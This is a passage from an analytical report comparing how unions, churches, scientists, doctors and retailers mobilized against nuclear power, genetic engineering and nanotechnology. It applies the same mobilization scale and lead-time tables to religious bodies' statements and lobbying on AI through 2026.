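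Fermi 1 partly melted in October 1966. Five years later, Michigan's state union federation asked the Commission to approve another plant as soon as possible. This suggests that a serious accident close to home is not always enough to turn a constituency against a technology.

The three unions in 1956 and the federation in 1971 both acted while the Commission was considering a particular plant, but they wanted opposite decisions.

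### The churches' five-year study

The National Council of Churches, a federation of mostly Protestant and Orthodox denominations, took much longer. Birch (1978), in *Energy Ethics Reaches the Church's Agenda*, explained why churches had paid little attention to energy. Hunger had urgent pictures and an obvious remedy, but a congregation couldn't ship electricity to the poor. Many churchgoers also doubted there was an energy crisis, and those who believed in one usually saw it as a management problem rather than a moral one.

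The Council's work began in the fall of 1974, when its Division of Church and Society asked the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the biologist René Dubos to lead a study of plutonium as a reactor fuel (level 1). In March 1976 the Council called for a moratorium on commercial plutonium use (level 2). Birch attributes the vote to the division, but the National Council of Churches' *Plutonium economy* (1976) attributes it to the governing board. In the background statement, the Council admitted that it lacked expertise and had neglected energy as a whole, and asked for a much wider study.

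The study involved 120 people, including theologians, scientists, union representatives and people from the energy industry. Some worried that the result would be hostile to technology, others that it would put the environment ahead of jobs and the needs of poor countries, and others that it would be too vague to matter. The draft went to the governing board for a first reading in May 1978, with a vote due in November. The draft described two opposing views: that an oil and gas shortage would hurt the poor most and so required more nuclear power and coal, and that nuclear power endangered life on earth.

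The board evidently could not settle the matter that November, because it was still debating the statement in May 1979, about six weeks after the Three Mile Island accident. This time it voted 120 to 26 for a national energy policy that would not need nuclear fission, according to Christianity Today's *NCC*.

### What Three Mile Island changed for the churches

The committee had been drafting for about three years when the accident happened, and its 1978 text had already judged that the risks of relying on coal and nuclear fission were close to unacceptable.

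The accident's clearest effect was probably on procedure. A policy statement normally needed two readings at successive meetings. The day before the May meeting, the Council's executive committee waived the first reading, and the board changed its agenda twice to make time for the debate. The board had met in May and November the year before, so the waiver probably saved about six months.

The accident may also have hardened the recommendation. Birch wrote that the 1978 draft gave no particulars for an alternative national policy, while the 1979 statement was explicit that the country should be able to do without fission. But nearly half of the 173 delegates were attending their first meeting, so turnover on the board could also explain the firmer line and the large majority. Industry officials had lobbied delegates beforehand to soften the text, which suggests they thought the result was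 still open.

The statement left the Council at level 2. Christianity Today mentioned no accompanying budget or campaign, and the Council's leaders disagreed on what the statement required. The chairman of the drafting committee wanted a gradual decline in nuclear power and denied calling for an immediate shutdown. The Council's president called for significant steps at once and said starting a new plant would violate the policy.

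The Central Conference of American Rabbis, the organization of Reform rabbis, reached level 2 much faster than the Council. Its *Nuclear Energy* (1975) called for safety standards, international controls and strict limits on plutonium, which members were unlikely to oppose. Its one sharp demand was that energy producers accept full responsibility for accidents and receive no public subsidy, which conflicted with a 1957 law that capped their liability. The Council's statement took almost five years and was harder on its supporters, because it opposed the growth of an industry in which some members worked.

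### Scientists and doctors

No large established association led the opposition in either profession. Scientists who wanted to act founded a new organization, the Union of Concerned Scientists. It began in late 1968, largely among faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Piazza and Perretti, 2019, *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*). In March 1969 it published an appeal to use science and technology to address social and environmental problems, and it later turned to nuclear power. By 1972 it was challenging the Atomic Energy Commission's rules for emergency cooling, the system meant to stop a reactor from melting if it loses its normal coolant. The Commission's hearings on those rules gave the group a place to present its technical criticism, as the licensing rules had for the unions in 1956.

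The Union of Concerned Scientists was never dormant, but it shows another way for a silent constituency to be heard. Members who can't persuade their association to act, or don't want to wait for it, can start a smaller group. Because nobody joined the new group for other reasons, it can take a position with almost no risk of losing members, but it represents far fewer people.

Physicians for Social Responsibility is closer to a dormant group that became active again. Doctors in Boston founded it in 1961 to warn about the medical effects of nuclear war, and it had become inactive by the early 1970s. The pediatrician Helen Caldicott helped revive it in 1978, and nuclear power was at first a main concern. The group bought an advertisement in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about the dangers of nuclear power. The advertisement happened to appear just after the accident at Three Mile Island,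 and several hundred doctors joined.

That was a move to level 3, and the group had committed the money before the accident. Without the accident, the advertisement would still have appeared but would probably have recruited far fewer members. The group soon returned most of its attention to nuclear weapons, so people who joined because of the accident ended up supporting a different campaign.

### Political openness

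The unions, scientists and doctors used hearings, courts or advertisements, whereas many West German opponents occupied building sites. Kitschelt (1986) argued in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* that the political system explains such differences. He compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, where similar alliances of industry and officials promoted nuclear power. He classified each country by how open its politics was to new demands and how well its government could carry out its decisions.

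| Country | Open to new demands | Able to carry out policy | How opponents mostly acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Through parties and a referendum |
| United States | Yes | No | Through hearings, lawsuits and ballots |
| France | No | Yes | Through demonstrations and site occupations |
| West Germany | No | No | Through occupations and lawsuits |

In open political systems, opponents tended to work through existing institutions and win changes in procedure, as the American unions did in 1957. Where governments were weak at carrying out policy, opponents could often delay plants they couldn't ban. Kitschelt was skeptical of litigation, noting that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a nuclear license. It was therefore typical that the unions' 1960 victory did not last.

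A rival explanation is that governments protect nuclear power most where they have no strong oil companies to rely on. That fits France and the United States, but Kitschelt pointed out that West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries and still retreated from nuclear power. A bigger problem for his own explanation is that he had only one country for each of the four possible combinations, so anything else peculiar to a country could account for its result.

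Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* covers a larger sample, 18 wealthy countries before the Chernobyl accident. Political institutions affected what movements achieved, but so did public opinion, conflict among elites and how realistic the goal was. Which political conditions mattered depended on what the movement wanted. These findings support Kitschelt's general idea but make it harder to turn into a simple forecast.

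Openness also does little to predict timing, since a country's institutions hardly change from one year to the next. For early conflicts over particular plants, Kitschelt pointed to local conditions that had reliably predicted protest in case studies. These included whether the area already had polluting industry, its settlement pattern, whether the community received payments for hosting the plant, and how secretive local leaders were. Someone forecasting where data centers will meet opposition could check most of these before a developer announces a site.

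### Protest after cancelled plants

Piazza and Perretti tested whether giving up one project calms a company's opponents. They studied 237 nuclear reactors that American utilities planned from 1953 onward, 108 of which the utilities later cancelled. They matched the reactors to counties within 100 miles and counted 341 anti-nuclear protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1995.

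| Each additional reactor within 100 miles | Associated change in anti-nuclear protests |
|---|---|
| Still in development | +18% |
| Cancelled | +27% |
| Completed | −14% |

A completed reactor was also associated with about 2% more protests on other subjects, which suggests that some defeated activists took up other causes. Piazza and Perretti argue that a cancellation makes activists more ambitious and attracts recruits. Their example is Montague, Massachusetts, where a farmer, Sam Lovejoy, sabotaged a weather tower at a proposed nuclear site in 1974. The utility postponed the plant the next year. Lovejoy and others then helped found the Clamshell Alliance to oppose a plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400 people in 1977.

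The percentages describe small absolute changes. If all 341 protests had occurred in the 2,025 counties studied, the average county would have had fewer than 0.006 a year, and a 27% increase on that is still very small. The cancellations also may not have caused the later protests. Comparing each county with itself over time removes fixed differences between places, but a growing local movement could have produced both the cancellation and the later protests. Many utilities also cancelled plants because of rising costs and weak demand, so activism was not always the reason.

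The Dutch postponement of new nuclear plants after Chernobyl had no such effect, perhaps because it covered every plant at once. When an American utility cancelled one reactor, others nearby were still under construction. If that difference explains the result, a company that withdraws a single data center may see more organizing in neighboring counties.

The study counted protests, so it can't show whether cancellations also drew in churches, unions or medical societies. Protesters who have just won are likely to ask these organizations for help with the next site, but that is a guess.

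### How much warning each move gave

The table lists each organization's move, the first public sign that it was coming, and the time between the two. It includes only organizations that acted, so it can't show how many study groups or leaked letters led to no action.

| Organization and move | Level | First sign | Lead time | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto, electrical and paper workers' unions challenge Fermi 1, August 1956 | 4 | Murray discloses the safety advisers' doubts, June 1956 | Two months | A construction permit that left thirty days to object |
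| Michigan State AFL-CIO lobbies for Midland, October 1971 | 3 | None clear | None | The plant's pending application |
| Union of Concerned Scientists challenges cooling rules, 1972 | 3 | The group's first appeal, March 1969 | About three years | The Commission's hearings on the rules |
| Reform rabbis call for controls, 1975 | 2 | None clear | None | Unclear |
| National Council of Churches calls for a plutonium moratorium, March 1976 | 2 | The Mead and Dubos study, fall 1974 | About 18 months | The study's report |
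| Physicians for Social Responsibility advertises against nuclear power, March 1979 | 3 | The group's revival, 1978 | A year or less | New leadership, with the accident bringing in members |
| National Council of Churches adopts a policy against fission, May 1979 | 2 | The call for a wider study, March 1976 | About three years | The Council's own schedule, which the accident probably shortened |

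## Biotechnology and nanotechnology: mobilizations that came and one that did not

The nuclear disputes show what came before organizations acted, but not how often the same signs appear and no organization acts. Genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of materials a few billionths of a meter across) allow a comparison. Scientists, religious leaders and doctors all objected to genetic engineering, and a large public dispute over genetically modified (GM) food broke out in Europe in the late 1990s. Many campaigners, officials and scholars then expected the same to happen with nanotechnology, but no comparable dispute followed.

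### Scientists who asked for their own rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join a piece of DNA from one species to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. One planned experiment would have put a virus that causes cancer in mice and hamsters into a bacterium closely related to one that lives in people. The President's Commission, a federal panel on medical ethics, reports in *Splicing Life* (1982) that some of the first scientists in the field reacted by publishing a letter in the fall of 1973 asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. A second letter, in the summer of 1974, urged colleagues to hold off on certain experiments.

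In February 1975, 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California, along with four lawyers and a large group of journalists. The scientists proposed to lift the moratorium for most experiments, with stricter containment for riskier ones. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that were binding on all researchers with federal money.

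The scientists probably got what they wanted because they were asking for limits on themselves, and NIH depended on them for advice. They also changed their minds quickly. By 1982, no one had found an injury from the new organisms, most molecular biologists thought the original worries were exaggerated, and NIH had repeatedly relaxed its rules. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, and none passed. The dispute had started because experts were alarmed, so it lost much of its force when they stopped worrying.

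### Cambridge, 1976

The public argument was loudest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for gene-splicing research. *Current Opinion*, in the left-wing scientists' magazine Science for the People, attributes the city council's hearings to that plan and to an exposé in a local weekly. At the first hearing, on June 23, 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople, according to the transcript of MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). At the second, on July 7, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the experiments that NIH classed as more dangerous. It later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

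The council also created a citizens' board to advise it. In a letter of August 6, the Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected filling the board with declared supporters and opponents plus some neutral citizens. The board recommended that the research continue under special safeguards, and the council made its proposals law in February 1977. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported that Mayor Vellucci's amendment to ban the work failed. He then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

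Cambridge's ordinance copied the NIH guidelines but applied them to companies as well as universities. By 1979, New York, Maryland and five towns had followed its model. In early 1982, NIH's advisory committee decided against making its guidelines voluntary, and some members worried that states and towns would otherwise write stricter rules. Opponents in Cambridge had therefore influenced federal policy through their city council, without needing a national organization.

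### The 1980 letter to President Carter

On June 16, 1980, the US Supreme Court ruled by 5 to 4 that an inventor could patent a living organism, in this case a bacterium that broke down oil. Four days later, the general secretaries of the United States Catholic Conference, the Synagogue Council of America and the National Council of Churches jointly warned of "a new era of fundamental danger". (The cover letters of *Splicing Life* date their appeal to July, but the statement itself bears the date June 20.)

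The three leaders wanted President Carter to let a broad range of citizens advise the government on genetic engineering. They also promised to study the ethics of the subject themselves and to ask Congress to revise the patent laws. At the urging of Carter's science adviser, the President's Commission took up the subject in September. *Summing Up* (1983) dates the commission's work from January 1980, so the religious leaders did not create the commission. But genetic engineering was not among the studies Congress had assigned it, and it might never have covered the subject without them.

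The commission confirmed part of their complaint. It found that at least 15 federal agencies had an actual or potential role in genetic engineering and that none was responsible for the whole field. In its November 1982 report, it called fears of remaking human beings exaggerated but agreed that genetic engineering needed lasting government oversight by a body that scientists did not dominate. One option was a commission of 11 to 15 members from outside government. No such commission followed, although NIH's advisory committee later formed a working group on human gene therapy.

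The leaders' request for a study succeeded largely because it was easy to grant and a suitable panel already had staff. Their request on patents failed, and the patent office later granted patents on animals. On the five-level scale, the letter falls near the boundary between levels 2 and 3. It asked the president to act, as Michigan's labor federation had asked a congressman to help the Midland plant, but the organizations had committed little. The National Council of Churches (1986) adopted its formal policy on genetics on May 22 of that year, almost six years after its general secretary signed the letter. The World Council of Churches (1989) traced its own debate on genetics to a conference in June 1970, about ten years before the letter.

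### One organizer and his signers

In June 1983, the author Jeremy Rifkin, whose group had filed a brief against the patent in the 1980 case, organized a resolution against any genetic engineering that would change human heredity. Hilts (1983), in *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes*, counted about 75 signers, mostly religious leaders, from the television evangelist Jerry Falwell to the head of the Episcopal Church. They included 22 Catholic bishops, or 23 according to Time's *Clergymen warn about the implications of genetic engineering*.

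The agreement was weaker than the list of names suggested. The head of the Conservative rabbis' organization told Hilts that he would not object to work that directly benefited a living person. A spokesman for Falwell's Moral Majority also accepted gene engineering to cure disease. The president of the Southern Baptist Convention, James Draper, opposed it entirely. The campaign also prompted opposition from the Association for Retarded Citizens, which objected to any restriction that might stop research into cures.

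The resolution changed little, partly because such treatments were years away and officials had no decision to make. *Splicing Life* had already called for especially close scrutiny of inheritable changes seven months earlier.

Rifkin returned to the churches in 1995 with a narrower target, patents on human genes and on animals. The Roanoke Times (1995) called the campaign the "brainchild" of Rifkin and a task force within the United Methodist Church. About 185 religious leaders signed the appeal, including 91 Catholic bishops, according to Friend in *An Introduction to Genes and Patents*. The Associated Press gave the number as nearly 200 in the Roanoke Times' *Religious Leaders Speak Against Patenting Genes* (1995). Friend, a bishop, signed the appeal but thought Catholics should treat human and animal genes as separate questions. He also acknowledged that the appeal might be "a less than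 perfect way" to begin the discussion.

*The potential for a bigger agenda* (1995), in the biotechnology trade publication BioCentury, credited the appeal with bringing in many religious leaders who had been silent on the subject. It suggested that ambiguous wording helped, which fits the pattern of 1983. The signatures, like a unanimous vote on a vague resolution, were a poor guide to what the 80 religious bodies would do together.

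In June, a month after the appeal, the Southern Baptist Convention (1995) went further, calling for an immediate moratorium on patents on human and animal genes while encouraging genetic treatments for disease. BioCentury's *Baptists start a call for patent moratorium* (1995) reported that an estimated 95% of those present voted for it and that leaders planned a grassroots campaign aimed at Congress and the Clinton administration. That campaign would have put the Convention at level 3. But on July 3, BioCentury's *No aiding and abetting* (1995) described the dispute as a "small flare-up" that politicians seemed not to have noticed. The industry's trade association was keeping quiet to avoid feeding it.

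The Supreme Court did end patents on naturally occurring human genes in 2013, but the plaintiffs were associations of laboratory professionals, researchers and patients whom the patents affected directly, rather than churches.

Rifkin supplied the cause, the timing and most of the coordination in 1983, and shared that work with the Methodists in 1995. He was close to Salisbury's idea of an entrepreneur, except that he relied on the standing of existing organizations instead of recruiting members. Most of the 185 signatures were replies to the same request, though a forecaster might have counted them as 185 separate decisions. The Southern Baptist vote was better evidence of commitment because the delegates met under their own rules and could have voted no.

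### GM crops in Europe

In March 1996, the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people, after years of assurances that British beef was safe. That fall, American soybeans with Monsanto's GM variety mixed in began arriving in Europe. Soy goes into a large share of processed food, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid the GM variety. A clearly labeled paste made from GM tomatoes had sold well in British supermarkets since February 1996. The lack of choice therefore seems to have mattered to shoppers at least as much as the technology.

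BSE can't fully explain the anger that followed, though it is a popular explanation. Austria had recorded no cases by April 1997, when more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering. The review *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* links the change in opinion to BSE and to blood products contaminated with HIV and hepatitis B, although genetic engineering caused neither. Jaspers (2012), in *Not Another GMO*, adds scares over beef hormones, salmonella and dioxin.

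*The Emergence of a European Public* (Seifert, 2022) found that European disputes over biotechnology ran separately in each country until the second half of the 1990s, when they began to happen at the same time. The soy shipments probably contributed by bringing the same product to many countries at once and giving campaigners a common target.

Supermarkets did more than any church or professional body to keep GM food off European shelves. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and the biggest British chains followed in the spring of 1999. A few chains sold most of the country's groceries, many under their own names, so each had a reputation to protect. Dropping GM soy cost them fairly little, and each chain that did so made waiting riskier for the rest, much as in Granovetter's riot. The retailers don't fit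 the five-level scale well because they were protecting sales rather than lobbying.

Governments followed a similar pattern. Jaspers cites research on a "ratcheting-up" effect, in which European policy moved toward the strictest national rules, and on European governments' failure to coordinate. In June 1999, five countries said they would block new approvals, and the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004.

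### The British Medical Association's two statements

At its annual meeting in 1998, the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' professional body, resolved that GM food might affect long-term health and asked its science board to examine the evidence. In May 1999 the board published *The Impact of Genetic Modification on Agriculture, Food and Health*, which recommended a moratorium on commercial planting in Britain until scientists largely agreed about the long-term environmental effects. It also recommended a ban on the antibiotic-resistance genes that developers used as markers in GM food. Before publication, The Independent reported that the BMA spoke for 115,000 doctors.

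The BMA was able to act within a year partly because it had been publishing on pesticides and genetic modification since 1992. It also kept its members' own interests out of the dispute by setting aside GM drugs, which it praised in its statement. It warned that if public confidence did not improve, people might reject medical biotechnology too. Doctors therefore had reason to call for caution on crops both to protect patients from possible harm and to protect medical research from a public backlash.

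By then, the dispute was well under way and Britain's largest supermarkets were already dropping GM ingredients. The BMA's statement, a level 2 act, gave critics a respected ally but did not start the retreat.

Five years later, the board reviewed the evidence again. The British Medical Association's *Genetically modified foods and health* (2004) judged the potential for harm to health "very small" and found no reason to stop sales of existing GM food, disagreeing with two citizens' juries that had wanted sales halted. The board still opposed widespread commercial planting, but now mainly because it saw no clear benefit.

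News coverage made the change look larger than it was. FoodNavigator's *No evidence to prove GM foods are unsafe, says BMA* (2004) quoted the board's chairman, David Carter, on moving away from "hysteria", while the association's own press release on the same document was headlined *Further research is needed to address public concerns over GM foods* (2004). The BMA had softened its position on health after new studies, but public concern had also declined over the previous three years, so the evidence may not be the only reason. Either way, a forecaster can't assume that a professional body's position will last as long as the dispute.

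### Why the same crops met less resistance in the United States

American farmers were growing the same soybeans, and by 1999 GM varieties covered about half of the US crop. Farmers who had bought the seed were a large domestic constituency in favor of it, while European shoppers were eating a product that mostly benefited people elsewhere. There had also been no BSE case in the United States, and US food regulators required no special label on GM food, so most American shoppers never had to think about it.

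Surveys by George Gaskell, Martin Bauer and colleagues in the late 1990s found that Americans trusted their food regulators far more than Europeans trusted theirs. That trust could explain why American concern stayed low, but low concern also meant that the trust went untested. Market and government structure also mattered. American supermarkets depended less on their own brands than British ones did, and American states had no vote on federal approvals, while a handful of European governments could block approvals for the whole EU. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, but because the technology was identical, a national forecast needs to consider who sells a product and who can veto it.

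### The nanotechnology revolt that did not happen

Nanotechnology seemed likely to repeat the European dispute over GM. Some carbon nanotubes resemble asbestos fibers, and popular books described tiny robots that would consume the earth. At a European Parliament meeting in early 2003, some participants called for a moratorium on research and use. In 2004, a British scientific review concluded that industry should treat nanoparticles as if they were hazardous. Campaigners moved to nanotechnology from the GM dispute, according to Corporate Watch's *How Many Anti-Nano Angels Can Dance on the Head of a Pin?*, which describes a group unfurling a banner at an industry conference in December 2004.

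Experts expected trouble too. In *Nanotoxicology*, toxicologists urged open communication to avoid the "pitfalls" of GM organisms. *Factors influencing societal response of nanotechnology* reports interviews with 17 experts, 15 of whom compared nanotechnology with genetic modification when discussing food and pesticides.

Some unions took positions on nanotechnology. In March 2007, the international federation of food workers' unions, which covered more than 12 million workers, approved a resolution on it, according to Scitizen's *Agriculture and Food Workers Challenge Nanotechnologies* (2007). Friends of the Earth's *No Nanotech in Food or Agriculture* (2008) describes the resolution as a call for a moratorium in food and agriculture. In July 2007, more than forty groups published principles for strict oversight in ETC Group's *Broad International Coalition Issues Urgent Call for Strong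 Oversight of Nanotechnology* (2007). The press contacts included officials of the AFL-CIO and the food workers' federation. In June 2008, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2008) called for precaution, and its press release compared the danger with the asbestos scandal.

These positions were at level 2, and most of the public never joined in. Jaspers cites survey results from 2006 and 2010 showing that fewer than half of Europeans had heard of nanotechnology. Protesters disrupted official debates in France in 2009 and 2010, but the disruption did not spread. ETC Group's *Nanogeopolitics* still forecast trouble after governments had spent more than $50 billion on the technology through 2009. ETC Group is a campaign group that had warned about nanotechnology for years.

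### Why it stayed quiet

Jaspers credits European officials for the lack of mobilization against nanotechnology. The European Commission had much more at stake in nanotechnology than in GM crops, with €3.5 billion in planned spending for 2007 to 2013. It wanted to avoid another GM dispute, so it funded safety research early, spent almost €19 million on projects about ethics, law and society, and adapted existing rules bit by bit. Many companies also wanted clear rules. In the United States, safety's share of the federal nanotechnology budget rose from 2.9% to 6.6% between 2005 and 2011, according to *Engineered nanomaterials*.

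Torgersen and Schmidt (2013), in *Frames and comparators*, consider it speculative that this outreach prevented a conflict. They note that people discussed GM crops mainly as a risk and nanotechnology mainly as economic progress. They also name food as a common trigger for disputes over technology. The French protests are another reason for doubt, because they took place at the debates that officials had organized to involve the public.

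In interviews in *Finding Political Opportunities*, leaders of environmental, consumer and labor groups blamed the power of industry and the Commission's support for it. Industry power can't explain the difference by itself, since Monsanto was powerful too. Jaspers also notes that campaign groups had little staff or money to spare while they were fighting over GM crops and a major EU chemicals law. This fits the Australian evidence that organizations can take on only a few new issues.

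The most persuasive explanation is that nanotechnology had no widely known product that people could not avoid, though fear of a revolt may have helped keep one from appearing. Pesticide makers worried about a GM-style rejection, and *Nanopesticides and Nanofertilizers* reports that this risk contributed to their declining interest in nanotechnology. But the review attributes the decline more to nanotechnology having offered them little they needed.

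| Condition | GM crops in Europe | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists warned of possible harm | Yes | Yes |
| Critics called for a moratorium | Yes | Yes |
| Experienced campaigners took up the issue | Yes | Yes |
| Large companies stood to profit | Yes | Yes |
| A product reached most kitchens without a clear label | Yes, from 1996 | None that became widely known |
| Buyers rejected it under pressure | Yes, supermarkets | No comparable boycott |

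The first four conditions were present in both cases, so a forecaster in 2004 could not have used them to predict which dispute would grow. The last two differed, but anyone who knows the outcome can find a difference to explain it, so a forecaster would have to test those two conditions on other technologies.

### Why failures belong in the record

Suppose critics call for a moratorium on 20 new technologies and two of the calls lead to widespread mobilization. A historian who studies only those two will find that a call came first both times and may conclude that such calls reliably predict mobilization. A forecaster who relied on that conclusion would be wrong 18 times out of 20. These numbers are invented because no one has a full list of the calls that failed. Nanotechnology is an unusual failure, since scholars studied it closely only because they had expected a fight. They rarely study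 why a technology met no opposition when nobody had expected any.

The prediction was also hard to score because "the next GM" did not specify an organization, a level of activity or a date. A fair test would count the prediction as failed for 2003 to 2010, even if it failed because of early regulation.

In the table below, lead times were shortest where a court, a council or a public appeal set the timing. The longest lead time, almost six years, came where an organization followed its own procedures.

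| Event | Level | First sign | Lead time | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists urge a pause in some experiments, summer 1974 | 3 | Their first letter, fall 1973 | Under a year | Plans for risky experiments |
| Cambridge council halts some research, July 1976 | A venue, so none | The newspaper exposé | Weeks | Harvard's planned laboratory |
| Three religious federations write to Carter, June 1980 | 2, close to 3 | The patent ruling | Four days | The same ruling |
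| Religious leaders sign Rifkin's resolution, June 1983 | 1 | None clear | None | Rifkin's request |
| National Council of Churches adopts a genetics policy, May 1986 | 2 | Its 1980 pledge to study the subject | Almost six years | Its own procedures |
| Southern Baptists call for a patent moratorium, June 1995 | 2 | The joint appeal, May 1995 | One month | The appeal, just before their annual meeting |
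| British supermarkets drop GM ingredients, 1998 to 1999 | Outside the scale | Soy shipments, fall 1996 | About 18 months for the first chain | Shoppers' complaints and rivals' decisions |
| British Medical Association calls for a planting moratorium, May 1999 | 2 | Its 1998 annual meeting | Under a year | The public dispute |
| Expected revolt against nanotechnology, 2003 to 2010 | 2 for the unions | Calls for a moratorium, 2003 | No revolt came | None |

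## Religious bodies and AI

In 1980, three religious federations took four days to write to President Carter about genetic engineering, and one of them took almost six more years to adopt a policy on it. In many religious bodies, a leader can speak at once, but committing the whole body takes a procedure that follows its own schedule. Religious leaders made statements about AI early, but lobbying on particular bills began only in 2025.

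### Who may speak

A pope can issue formal teaching without a vote. Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, said within days that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution with *Rerum Novarum* (1891), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and published it ten days later. Anyone who had noticed the choice of name and looked up the anniversary could have made a good guess at the date.

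Lobbying national legislatures is mostly a job for each country's bishops. In the United States, the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) normally meets in full only in June and November. Between meetings, an Administrative Committee of officers, committee chairmen and regional representatives acts as its board. The chairmen can also write to Congress together, as six of them did about AI in June 2025.

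Authority in the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, comes from the churches, whose delegates, called messengers, vote once a year. A Resolutions Committee chooses among drafts that messengers submit and can write its own, according to Wingfield (2026) in *SBC Resolutions Committee wades into hot topics*. Messengers may then amend or delete each proposed resolution. Resolutions are not binding, but a former head of the Convention's policy office, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), called them a serious sign of Baptist consensus in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023).

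Independent pastors don't need anyone's approval to preach about AI. Joseph Hutchinson, who preaches to about 150 people in Orangeburg, South Carolina, told them that "AI wants to be God". *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) reports that he has heard more anxiety about AI than about any other subject in some 50 years of preaching. Thousands of such sermons could change what voters worry about, but there is no organization that could turn them into a demand on Congress.

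### From a text to a letter to Congress

A religious body can send its first letter to legislators soon after it adopts a position. In June 2023, Southern Baptist messengers adopted a resolution on AI. Alford (2023) reported in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence* that the resolution would guide the denomination's lobbyists. That summer, the president of the convention's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission cited the resolution in a letter to members of the House (ERLC, 2023).

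Catholic bishops have twice approached Congress about four months after a new Church text appeared. The Vatican issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a long doctrinal note on AI, in late January 2025, and the six chairmen wrote to Congress on June 9, citing the note among their sources. *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared on May 25, 2026, and bishops were visiting congressional offices on September 16. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but both times the Church already employed people to deal with Congress, and the new text gave them material to use. The National Council of Churches had no comparable campaign ready when it turned against nuclear fission in 1979.

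Keeping up the effort is harder. In 2025 the Baptist policy office produced a guide to AI for Christians. In June 2026, two weeks after the pope's encyclical, the messengers adopted 11 resolutions, none of them about AI policy (Baptist Message, *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions*, 2026). The closest accepted digital tools as an aid to worship but not as a replacement for meeting in person.

### What moved evangelicals in the 1970s

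Historians disagree about the Moral Majority, the best-known case of American churches entering politics. The Baptist pastor Jerry Falwell founded it in June 1979, and it registered conservative churchgoers to vote and helped make white evangelicals a Republican constituency.

The historian Randall Balmer, most fully in *Bad Faith* (2021), traces evangelical leaders' entry into politics to a threat to church schools. In 1971 a federal court ruled that private schools that discriminated by race could not be tax-exempt. In 1976 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) revoked the exemption of Bob Jones University, a fundamentalist college that banned interracial dating. In August 1978 the IRS proposed requiring private schools that had opened or grown while local public schools were desegregating to prove that they did not discriminate. It received more than 100,000 letters, mostly hostile, and Congress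 blocked the plan in 1979. Balmer also notes that in 1971 the Southern Baptists had asked for laws allowing abortion in some circumstances. The conservative organizer Paul Weyrich later said that the dispute over schools, not abortion, had brought evangelical leaders into politics.

In *God's Own Party* (2010), Daniel K. Williams describes evangelical leaders building ties to the Republican Party from the 1940s, then reacting to the Supreme Court's rulings against school prayer in 1962 and 1963, and to feminism, gay rights and abortion. On this view, the tax dispute was one of several grievances for people who were already moving toward politics.

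The dates support Balmer on timing. The Moral Majority was founded ten months after the IRS proposal, but more than six years after *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that legalized abortion nationwide. Its first executive director, Robert Billings, had organized Christian schools against the IRS. But the tax dispute can't explain why the movement kept growing after Congress had removed the threat, or why by 1980 the Southern Baptists wanted to ban nearly all abortions. Weyrich's recollection is also weaker evidence than the dates, since he was an organizer describing his own success years afterwards.

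The two accounts imply different signs to watch for. If Balmer is right, the trigger would be a government decision that threatened something churches own, such as a rule on automated hiring that covered religious schools or a limit on chatbots that applied to a church's counseling service. Churches might then mobilize against AI regulation. Nothing like that has happened yet. If Williams is right, the statements of the past several years are the slow early part of the process, and party ties matter a great deal. Those ties would discourage many evangelical leaders from pushing for stronger AI rules, because President Trump has largely rejected calls for them.

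### The record to December 2026

The levels below use the same scale as for other constituencies. A letter to legislators counts as level 2, close to 3, unless the religious body also sends people, spends money or recruits its members to lobby.

| Date | Body | Act | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican bioethics body | Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM and others | 2 |
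| June 2023 | Southern Baptist Convention | Adopts a resolution on AI | 2 |
| Summer 2023 | Its policy office | Writes to members of the House | 2, close to 3 |
| January 2025 | Two Vatican departments | Publish *Antiqua et Nova* | 2 |
| May 2025 | Evangelical and other Christian leaders | Sign a letter to President Trump | 1 |
| June 2025 | Six USCCB chairmen | Write to Congress on AI principles | 2, close to 3 |
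| June 2025 | National Association of Evangelicals | Opposes a bar on state AI laws and asks members to write to Congress | 3 |
| May 2026 | Leo XIV | Publishes *Magnifica Humanitas* | 2 |
| September 2026 | USCCB | Creates a task force and sends bishops to lobby Congress | 3 |
| October 2026 | Leo XIV | Addresses AI researchers at the Vatican | 1 |
| October 2026 | Bishops' conferences of the European Union | Issue a declaration on AI | 2 |
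| November 2026 | USCCB | Adds AI companies to its investment rules | 3 |

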